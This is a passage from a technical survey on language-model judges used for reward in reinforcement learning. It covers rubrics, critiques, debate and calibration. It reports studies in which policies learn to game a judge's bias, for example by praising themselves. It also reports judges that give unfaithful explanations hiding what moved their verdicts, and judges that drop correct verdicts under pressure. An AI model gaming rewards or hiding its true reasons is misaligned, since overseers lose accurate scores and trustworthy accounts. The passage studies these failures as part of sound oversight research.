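The comparison shows convincingly that the rubrics missed something strong judges detect when told to look for it. It is weaker evidence that the trained model's answers were worse overall, because that depends on how much a reader values completeness, and no people rated the full answers. To test that, doctors could compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Repeating the comparison but asking the judges only which answer is better would show how much the instructions mattered.

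Better verification still helped when quality was judged without a rubric. Using the strong verifier instead of the weak one cut the drop in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Reproducing reward hacking with a known bias

Reward hacking is hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows an answer's true quality or all of the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer with the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a blessing, or self-praise. Hacking had begun when the total score diverged from the rubric score and the feature became common among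 high-scoring answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on two datasets, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. On the instruction-following dataset, it began at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Hacking began sooner when a feature had accompanied good answers more often early in training, because rewarding those answers also rewarded the feature. In the two runs without hacking, the features were probably rare in those tasks, and longer training might have produced hacking there too.

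The policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, down from 31.7 before training. Training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3. The drop did not show up on Arena-Hard, which compares pairs of answers. There the policy scored 10.5, slightly above the 10.3 it scored before training.

This experiment shows that a policy can find a judge's bias on its own and that the bias can cause the harm. It is weaker evidence of how fast this happens in practice, because real biases are usually less consistent than a fixed bonus.

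### Rubric dropout

If the policy learns tricks because the same criteria reward them at every step, varying the criteria should make the tricks work less reliably. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. All answers to a prompt were scored with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remained comparable.

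Dropout doesn't change which answers have the advantage on average. Let *a<sub>k</sub>* be the points by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion *k*. If training drops each criterion with probability *f*, the answer's total lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k a_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With *f* = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The reward is therefore noisier for an answer whose lead comes from one criterion, which is often the case when the answer relies on a trick. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

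GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used to track quality. The table shows the scores Claude gave on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size and subject | Best score without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score with 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
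| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, a run without dropout would have scored higher if stopped at its peak than a run that continued with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a team can't tell where the peak is, though a stopping signal such as the self-internalization gap might help more. The experiment had only one run per setting, so the smaller differences could be chance.

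Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If two criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability 0.5 removes that requirement only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes it half the time. Doing so improved results further at every model size and in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers made results worse, with a late score of 27.0 in medicine for the 8B policy.

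Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. Yang and colleagues measured quality by having a stronger judge apply rubrics, so they didn't test whether dropout also reduces the padding and extra errors that Mahmoud's judges found when grading without a rubric.

### How editing a rubric changes the standard

People revise rubrics to make them clearer, then usually check that the judge still does well on a validation benchmark. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that this check can miss serious changes. Edits that seemed natural and kept the same criteria preserved performance on the benchmark but reduced accuracy in another domain by up to 27.9 percent, an effect the paper calls *rubric-induced preference drift*. Models trained on the judge's preferences acquired the same bias.

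A revision can also change how strict the rubric is. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems, accepting a report only if it passed every check. With hand-written checks, 96 to 98 percent of the correct reports passed. With checks written by Claude Opus 5.5, only 2 to 8 percent did, mostly because it added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem. Switching between three judge models changed these rates by only a few points. The comparison favors the hand-written checks, since the researchers designed them around errors they had planted, but it shows that a judge may seem harsh because of the rubric it was given.

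Two rubrics got worse when a model was asked to review them. The share of correct reports that passed the first, which was hand-written, fell from 97 to 6 percent. The second, which a model had already revised using human labels, included a check for any other real weakness that the report left out. During self-review, the model deleted this check as too vague, and the share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100 percent to between 8 and 25 percent.

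Overall accuracy can hide such failures. One model-written rubric passed 5.6 percent of correct reports and caught 98.6 percent of flawed ones. It would be 89 percent accurate on a test set in which 90 percent of reports are flawed, but only 52 percent accurate on a balanced set. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

Asgari and colleagues identify which checks are responsible by dividing each rejection equally among the checks that the report failed. If a report fails three checks, each gets a third. These shares count as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct. Of 186 checks that self-review deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had received any blame. The best safeguard combined this measure with a rule against deleting checks learned from human labels, and it kept nine of ten drifting series of revisions within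 5 points of their starting quality.

### One criterion at a time or all together

A judge can check each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one call. Separate calls prevent a good impression on one criterion from influencing the next, and they prevent the order of the criteria from affecting the verdicts. But they cost more, and may not improve accuracy enough to justify it.

For short texts, the evidence suggests that judging each criterion in a separate call usually works about as well as judging all the criteria together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods using three inexpensive language models and 5,003 pairs of text and criterion, drawn from nine sets of material such as essays, chemistry answers and dialogues. The methods were within 5 points of each other in 16 of 27 comparisons, and the result was unclear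 in seven. Judging everything together was better in two and worse in two. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because much of the cost came from the text that the judges wrote.

Checking several criteria in one call can make a judge less accurate when the record is long. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, grouping criteria made little consistent difference for research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens. For coding records, which averaged 49,400 tokens, all six judges lost accuracy when they checked four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points. The evidence for each criterion was spread across many steps, and the judge had to search for all of it at once. Separate calls are safer for long records, but each call sends the whole record again. Placing the record before the criterion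 should let a provider reuse its stored processing of the record. The prompts used by Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion first, which mostly prevented this reuse.

*Decision models* are designed to judge everything together, and they return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing an explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Each was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most six of 27 comparisons. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much.

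A decision model is less useful as a second opinion, because it tends to make the same mistakes as language models. On graded scales, the language models repeated 96 percent of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50 percent if the errors had been independent. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16 to 21 percent. The difference may be because that study used clear yes/no criteria, while human ratings on a graded scale can depend on conventions that none of the judges had seen.

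### Comparison with human graders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested whether splitting up a rubric brings a judge closer to expert graders. It compared what this report calls absolute scoring, in which a single prompt described each level of the scale and asked for one score, with two forms of rubric grading. One judged listed items separately and added up the verdicts. The other had a model turn the scale into weighted subcriteria.

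The single prompt usually did best. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the single prompt's average error on student essays was 13.4 percent of the scale, compared with 13.6 percent for weighted subcriteria. On replies to harmful requests, the errors were 9.8 percent with the single prompt and 23.5 percent with subcriteria. For biology answers, where experts had already listed the required items, GPT-4.1's error was 12.0 percent with one prompt and 14.4 percent when it judged the items separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3 to 15.5 percent when it judged the items separately, so splitting may help weaker judges more. The subcriteria were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had set their weights using synthetic examples, which may not have resembled the real answers.

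RAND also compared GPT-4.1, using the single prompt, with non-experts. On essays, the model's error was 3 percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On biology answers, it was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants, a difference that could be due to chance. RAND estimates that the model cost less than a thousandth as much as the assistants. With only three people in each group, this is preliminary evidence that a model can replace untrained graders on such tasks. The model gave one overall score, so the comparison doesn't show that rubric grading can replace them.

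## Open critique: before the verdict, after it, or as evidence for another judge

Unlike a rubric, an open critique lets the judge report a fault that nobody anticipated. Its effect on the verdict depends on when the judge writes it and who reads it. The judge can write it before the verdict as reasoning, after the verdict as an explanation, or as evidence for a person or a second judge, who then decides.

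Suppose the critique of the seasons answer is "The last sentence is wrong; the Earth is closest to the Sun in January." The critique can lower the grade if the judge writes it before the verdict, but can only justify the grade if the judge writes it afterwards. A second judge can use the critique to correct a mistake only if it knows or can work out which month is right.

Early research on critiques tested them as evidence for people. Saunders and colleagues (2022) had models criticize summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than they found unaided, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested critics of model-written code. The critics helped reviewers find real flaws but also invented some, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

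### Critique first or verdict first

A language model writes from left to right, so each word can depend only on the prompt and the words before it. If *x* is the prompt, *c* the critique and *v* the verdict, the probabilities of a whole reply in the two orders are

$$\underbrace{P(c \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, c)}_{\text{critique first}} \qquad \underbrace{P(v \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, v)}_{\text{verdict first}}$$

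A critique can affect the judge's own verdict only if the judge writes it before giving the verdict. It could help by making the judge look for evidence, or do harm by committing the judge to a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested both orders in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They used the judge's verdicts to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. It saw one criterion at a time and replied in one of three formats: a critique followed by True or False, True or False followed by a critique, or True or False alone. GPT-OSS-120B, which played no part in training, then graded each trained policy on two sets of test questions per subject. Two policies, two judges and four test sets make 16 settings.

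The table averages the published scores over the eight settings for each judge. The last column adds up to more than 16 because of two ties.

| Judge's output | Average score, Qwen2.5-3B as judge | Average score, GPT-OSS-20B as judge | Settings where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 0.341 | 0.352 | 3 |
| Verdict only | 0.349 | 0.350 | 3 |
| Verdict, then critique | 0.359 | 0.353 | 12 |

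Putting the verdict first was best or tied for best in all eight settings with the weaker judge, but in only four of eight with the stronger one, where the averages hardly differ. The 16 settings aren't independent, because they come from eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, each tested on two sets of questions.

Zhang and colleagues offer anchoring as one possible explanation. A weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then give a verdict that agrees with it. For example, it might wrongly write that the seasons answer gives the Earth's distance from the Sun as the cause, and then mark "names the lean of the axis as the cause" as False. If the judge gave its verdict first, the same critique would not affect it.

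Anchoring may not be the whole explanation. If it were, a judge that gives only a verdict should do as well as one that writes its critique afterwards, because neither has a critique to anchor on. But with the weaker judge, dropping the critique gave an improvement of only 0.008, compared with 0.018 for moving it after the verdict. Expecting to justify a verdict may make the judge more careful, or the difference may be noise. The prompts also differed, since the verdict-only prompt told the judge to include no reasoning. A more direct test of anchoring would insert critiques with known mistakes and count how often the verdict follows them.

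The order also changed which errors the judges made. Measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, judges that gave the verdict first correctly accepted more criteria but correctly rejected fewer. This order had the highest overall accuracy in only five of eight settings, so it mainly made the judges more lenient. With GRPO, leniency does little harm if it raises the scores of all answers to a question equally, but it is harmful if it hides a difference between a good answer and a bad one.

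The weaker judge tied 34 to 46 percent of pairs when it gave the verdict first, compared with 26 to 38 percent when it wrote the critique first. The policies still turned out better with the verdict first, so some of the extra distinctions it made after writing a critique were probably mistakes.

A check with a larger policy and judge, both Qwen2.5-7B, gave weaker support for putting the verdict first. That order did better on three of four test sets, by 0.001 to 0.009, but worse by 0.035 on the fourth, so its average was slightly lower. The case for verdict first is therefore strongest for small judges. With this order, a team that needs only the reward can also stop the judge once it has written the verdict, since later text can't change the score.

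### Do explanations reveal what moved the verdict?

In seven of Zhang and colleagues' eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it. This is unsurprising, because the judge can write the later critique to fit a verdict it has already given. But an explanation can support a verdict and still leave out what caused it. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the decision.

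Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested the faithfulness of judges' explanations by adding irrelevant labels to the answers being judged. Six judges each compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, naming the better one and then giving a reason. The researchers invented the labels, such as a date of 2025 on one answer and 1950 on the other, and then swapped them. A judge that ignored the labels would choose the first answer equally often both times. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first creative text 71 percentage points more often when that text was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950, and GPT-4o's choices on the factual questions shifted by 30 points. In both cases, the judge never mentioned the date.

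On average, the judges mentioned the cues in about 10 percent of factual cases and 2 percent of creative ones. These averages slightly overstate the problem because they include gender labels, which the judges had little reason to mention since the labels had almost no effect on the verdicts.

Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions on factual questions. They mentioned the date in 46 and 57 percent of their reasons, respectively, but it still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of factual cases, although that label barely changed its verdicts. Whether a judge mentions a cue is therefore weak evidence of whether the cue affected its verdict.

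These judges gave the verdict first, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critique written beforehand would be more faithful. It might not be, since one judge in Gupta and colleagues' stakes experiment became more lenient without mentioning the stakes in its reasoning.

Another way to test an explanation is to challenge the verdict and see what the judge does with its reasons. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the question changed only 2 of 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judge to reconsider changed none. But when a follow-up message argued for the other answer, the judges reversed 49 percent of their verdicts. The most effective message, which said that outside experts disagreed, reversed 74 percent.

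Where human preferences were available, 64 percent of these reversals made the result worse. This happened because most of the original verdicts were correct, and the judges abandoned correct verdicts almost as often as incorrect ones when challenged (45 percent compared with 54 percent).

In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the message would favor without regard to the judge's verdict. The judges reversed only 19 percent of verdicts, and their choices didn't move towards the favored answer overall. The published rates imply that they reversed about 18 percent of the verdicts the message opposed and 21 percent of those it supported. The judges apparently reacted more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge. The rate for opposing messages is far below the 49 percent in the main test, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how the experimenters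 set up the challenge.

After a reversal, the new justification overlapped little with the old one (0.23 on average). Dutta and Moharir suggest that the judges were rationalizing. The better evidence for this is that the judges reversed correct and incorrect verdicts at similar rates. Low overlap alone doesn't show it, because an honest judge would also need different reasons to defend a different answer. The study covered only two related models and 100 pairs, so it can't show how common the problem is among current judges.

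### A critique for a second judge

A critique can help another judge even if it doesn't reveal why its author reached a verdict, as long as it points to something the other judge can check. Elasky and colleagues tested this with *proposer-critic debate*. One model, the proposer, answers a problem. A critic argues that the answer is right or that it is wrong, and the two exchange further arguments. A weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the answer is correct.

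The study used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles, for which a program can determine the right verdict. In the main comparison, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The study also compared a judge that saw only the answer with one that also saw a single critique. It scored judges by macro-F1, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate compared with self-defense | One critique compared with the answer alone |
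|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The differences are in percentage points, and those in the last two rows could be due to chance. With a simpler judge prompt, the first pair's gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, so the gains in the three successful pairs ranged from about 7 to 16 points.

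One programming problem shows how a critique can help. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program accepted any total of at least *n*. Without a critic, the judge checked the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

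Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to work. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairs where debate didn't work, the critic was no better than the judge. They differed by less than one point in one pair, and the critic was slightly worse in the other.

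These judges also checked answers less often when they had a critique. Among its correct verdicts, GPT-OSS-20B had verified the answer itself in 67 percent of cases when it saw only the answer, but in 16 percent when it also saw a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61 to 25 percent. The judges in the successful pairs checked in at least 97 percent of cases with a single critique. Claude Opus classified the transcripts and no human checked its work, so the large drops are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

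In one case, GPT-OSS-20B was the judge and failed to use a correct critique. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge incorrectly replied that the code handled 0 separately and approved the program with 99 percent confidence.

The evidence that the critic's advantage matters is stronger than the evidence that the judge's checking does. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, as it would if the judge simply copied the critic. Copying a critic that is no better than the judge would produce no gain, so the critic's advantage alone could explain all five results. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Pairing a strong critic with a judge that rarely checks would help do that. Checking should matter most when the critic is wrong, because a judge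 that copies will repeat the error.

The gain also shrinks as the judge improves. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the benefit of one critique fell from 18.5 to 4.6 points. The judge's macro-F1 with a critique stayed at about 0.85, while its macro-F1 without one rose from 0.66 to 0.80, so most of the original benefit came from making up for a weak judge. The critic and the new judge were the same model, so a separate call that only reviews the answer can apparently improve verdicts even when no stronger model is available.

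**One critique was enough.** In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Once the critic has pointed out a flaw that the judge can check, further argument adds little evidence. More text from the proposer's side doesn't help the way a critique does. On programming problems, adding a second model that defended its own separate answer did not clearly help one judge and lowered the other's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

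On the puzzles, reading the proposer's defense of its own answer reduced the share of cases in which Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected a correct answer from 21.0 to 2.5 percent, but raised the share in which it approved a wrong answer from 16.0 to 27.7 percent. Full debate brought wrongful approvals down to 18.5 percent and kept wrongful rejections below 1 percent. A single critique did about as well as a full debate while using roughly half the tokens. These results concern verdicts on finished answers, so they don't show whether longer debates would be more useful for training the debaters.

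### Invented faults and missed faults

A question such as "What is wrong with this answer?" assumes there is a fault, but models also invent faults when they are free to approve. Patent examination is a good test of this because the examiner can either allow an application or reject it on stated legal grounds. In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write examiners' reports for 480 real US patents, many of which went through several rounds of review. About 45 percent of the real reports allowed the application.

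The models often rejected applications that the examiner had allowed, citing conflicts with earlier inventions that didn't exist. Even the best models reached the examiner's decision only about half the time. Wang and colleagues also compared the legal grounds in the models' reports with those in the real ones. For obviousness, the models missed only 7.6 percent of the examiners' objections but had a fabrication rate of 47.6 percent. For eligibility (whether the law allows a patent on that kind of invention), they missed 48.8 percent and had a fabrication rate of 72.8 percent. The high rates on both measures for eligibility suggest that the models were too strict and also couldn't reliably tell when the rule applied.

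The benchmark treats the examiner's decision as correct, so some of the "invented" objections may be real problems that the examiner missed or chose not to raise. This is less likely when a model's objection relies on an earlier patent that doesn't disclose the feature in question.

The critics in the debate study mostly made the opposite error, endorsing wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that critics did this in 7 to 20 percent of all cases and objected to a correct answer in 0.8 to 10.7 percent. Because most answers were correct, the first range understates how often critics endorsed an answer when it was wrong. The table shows the first error as a share of wrong answers and the second as a share of correct answers.

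| Critic | Task | Wrong answers endorsed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Programming | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 37% | 16% |

The instructions probably explain part of the contrast with patents. The programming critics were told to agree with the proposer if the solution was reasonable, and warned that they would lose if they objected to a solution that the judge found correct. A patent examiner's job, however, is to look for grounds for rejection. The models and subjects also differed, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

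Critics invented faults more often in programming than in the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest this is because a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run it. In one case, a critic tracing a correct program skipped a line that updated a counter and concluded that the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. In the puzzles, a false objection is easier to expose because the judge can check it against several worked examples.

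Demanding proof from the judge doesn't necessarily prevent this. The original programming prompt required judges to find a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer. In one case, the proposer and critic both correctly described the program as sound, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that the code explicitly guarded against. Removing this and other skeptical instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 on answers alone from 0.66 to 0.75 but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 0.79 to 0.72, possibly in part because the scoring program could read fewer of its replies.

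Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong answer is the worse error in training because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. The difference is smaller with GRPO, which makes an answer less likely when it scores below its group's average. If the judge invents a fault in a good answer, GRPO can therefore train the policy to avoid that answer.

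Counting right and wrong verdicts can also hide invented faults. If a critic rejects the seasons answer because it supposedly gives the wrong angle for the Earth's axis, the verdict is right but the reason is false, and the critic has missed the July error. Reviewers classified 30 to 75 percent of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, meaning that the judge's work didn't justify them. Recchia and colleagues note that most research on AI oversight checks only whether the final decision is right. Their five datasets, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, include expert notes on what is wrong with each flawed solution, so a tester can check whether a critique names the real fault. For programming, an even simpler safeguard is to require the critic to supply a failing input and then run the program on it.

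## Probability elicitation: stated, sampled and read from the model

In the debate experiments, GPT-OSS-20B approved a faulty program with 99 percent confidence. A user who relied on that probability to decide whether to double-check the verdict would have missed the error. How reliable a probability is depends partly on how the user obtains it.

### Three routes to a probability

A probability can be stated by the judge, read from its token probabilities, or calculated by *sampling* its verdict several times. For example, if a program asks the judge ten times whether the seasons answer contains a factual error and gets seven yeses, the probability is 70 percent.

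Sampled and token probabilities both measure how likely the judge is to say yes. If the judge replies with a single word, sampling is a slow way to estimate the token probability. The two can differ when the judge reasons first, because each run may reason differently and the token probability reflects only one run. A stated probability is a number the judge writes, and it may not match either of the others.

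In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) estimate that stating a confidence costs 1.7 times as much as giving the label alone, and that taking four samples costs 4 times as much. Reading the label's token probability adds no cost, but many commercial models don't provide it.

### Expected scoring

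Token probabilities can also replace a judge's score with an average. If the judge gives score *k* a probability of *p*(*k*), the *expected score* on a scale from 1 to *K* is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,p(k)$$

The probabilities must first be rescaled to add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to words that aren't scores. In the earlier example, the judge wrote 4 for both the seasons answer and its corrected copy. The expected score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1 for the original and 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.45 for the corrected copy, so the corrected copy ranks higher. G-Eval, a method from 2023, scored texts this way.

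Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether averaging over a judge's probabilities is more accurate than taking its most probable verdict. Four judges evaluated pairs of answers with known human preferences, using scores from 1 to 9 as well as direct comparisons. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges gave absolute scores without reasoning, averaging raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

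The improvement came mostly from breaking ties. Llama's most probable scores tied in 35 percent of pairs, and the expected scores favoured the right answer in 69 percent of those. When the most probable scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. Expected scoring therefore reveals preferences hidden by rounding but does little to correct wrong ones.

Lengthening the scale from nine points to 99 didn't have the same effect. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 20 percent of pairs, up from 17 percent, and their accuracy fell to 81.7 percent.

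### Why reasoning first can hurt

Wang and colleagues also found that a judge's probabilities became more concentrated when it explained its reasoning before scoring. For GPT-4o's absolute scores, rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039. A judge that has just written "The July error is minor" will put nearly all its probability on a score that fits this remark, even if its probability was spread over several scores before.

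With expected scores, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases that involved scoring. For absolute scores on RewardBench, removing reasoning produced an average gain of 6.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o gained only 0.6, so the finding applies mainly to small judges. In direct comparisons, however, the small judges depended on reasoning. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained as a judge, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent on MT-Bench.

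These judges are old by current standards. If a newer judge always reasons before it answers, its expected score may be almost the same as the score it writes, and averaging its scores over several runs would capture its uncertainty better.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To measure calibration, or how well a judge's probabilities match the true frequencies, researchers sort the probabilities into bins, such as 0–10 percent and 10–20 percent. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the mean probability in a bin, *c<sub>m</sub>*, and the share of its cases where the event is true, *a<sub>m</sub>*, weighted by the number of cases *n<sub>m</sub>*. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the event is true and 0 otherwise:

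$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|a_m - c_m|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose five of ten answers contain an error. A judge that gives every answer a 50 percent chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are useless for finding the errors, and its Brier score is 0.5² = 0.25.

Another judge gives a 90 percent probability of error to five answers, four of which contain an error, and 10 percent to the other five, one of which does. Its calibration error is 0.10, because the actual error rates in the two groups are 80 and 20 percent. Eight of its probabilities are off by 0.1 and two by 0.9, so its Brier score is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/10 = 0.17. The second judge is less well calibrated than the first but has a better Brier score, because it separates answers with errors from those without.

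A third measure, *AUROC*, depends only on this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answer with an error gets a higher probability of error than a randomly chosen answer without one, counting ties as half. The first judge scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 0.8.

The Brier score also favors judges that report their uncertainty accurately. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.30 if it always reports 100 percent confidence. If it always reports 70 percent, it gets 0.21, a lower and therefore better score.

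### Stated against token probabilities

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg compared stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. For the stated version, the judge gave the probability that answer A was better than answer B. For the token version, it chose A or B, and Landesberg read the probability of "A". The table compares the average probability in each bin with how often A was better according to the reference scores.

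| Bin | Stated probability | A was better | Token probability | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most token probabilities were below 20 or above 80 percent. When the judge was almost certain to choose A, A was better only 61 percent of the time. A token probability measures how likely the judge is to write "A", and a judge can be sure to write "A" without strong evidence that A is better.

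The stated probabilities weren't very informative either. In the three middle bins, A was better 41, 53 and 46 percent of the time, so it was only slightly more likely to be better at a stated 69 percent than at a stated 29 percent. The average also counts every bin equally, so a bin with few pairs could have had a large effect on it.

Poorly calibrated estimates can still help decide which verdicts to check. When Landesberg asked the judge for a 95 percent confidence interval around each score, the interval contained the reference score only 74 percent of the time. But in a test on 500 prompts, correcting the judge's choice on the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26 percent of the possible improvement over picking prompts at random. Choosing prompts by the gap between the top two scores achieved 5 percent. The spread of five repeated scores was about as good as the intervals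 at predicting where corrections would help.

**The prompt can determine whether stated confidence or token probability looks better.** Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they calculated its token probability. The average token probability was 15 percent after the bare question and 73 percent after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

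The change in prompt also affected which answers got the highest probabilities. Token probabilities rose from an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.76, while stated confidence stayed at 0.70. Stated confidence was therefore better than token probabilities with the first prompt and worse with the second, although the answers were identical. The better signal clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, by either AUROC or calibration error.

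The models in this study were answering questions, not judging answers, but the result is still a reason not to generalize from Landesberg's comparison, which used only one prompt for the token probabilities. His finding that token probabilities were overconfident is more likely to hold elsewhere, since Kim and Kang found the same overconfidence in all 20 combinations with the original prompt.

**Stated probabilities cluster on round numbers.** In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values when it labeled a set of movie reviews as positive or negative, and it stated exactly 95 percent more than half the time. A team that accepts only confident labels could reach 97.9 percent accuracy by rejecting the least confident 23.6 percent, but to reach 98 percent it would have to reject 39.7 percent, because the model stated no confidence value in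 between. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found similar clustering in GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on a 0–100 scale. Other scales changed the pattern, so the stated numbers depend partly on the scale offered.

Merdjanovska and colleagues combined stated and token probabilities by averaging over the digits the model could have written. Suppose a judge writes "95", but gives the first digit a 60 percent chance of being 9 and a 40 percent chance of being 8, and the second digit an 80 percent chance of being 5 and a 20 percent chance of being 0. The digits average 8.6 and 4, so the combined value is 10 × 8.6 + 4 = 90. This treats the digits as independent, which is only approximately true. The method produced at least 630 different values per dataset, compared with 12 or fewer before. With it, the team would have to reject only 28.1 percent of labels to reach 98 percent accuracy.

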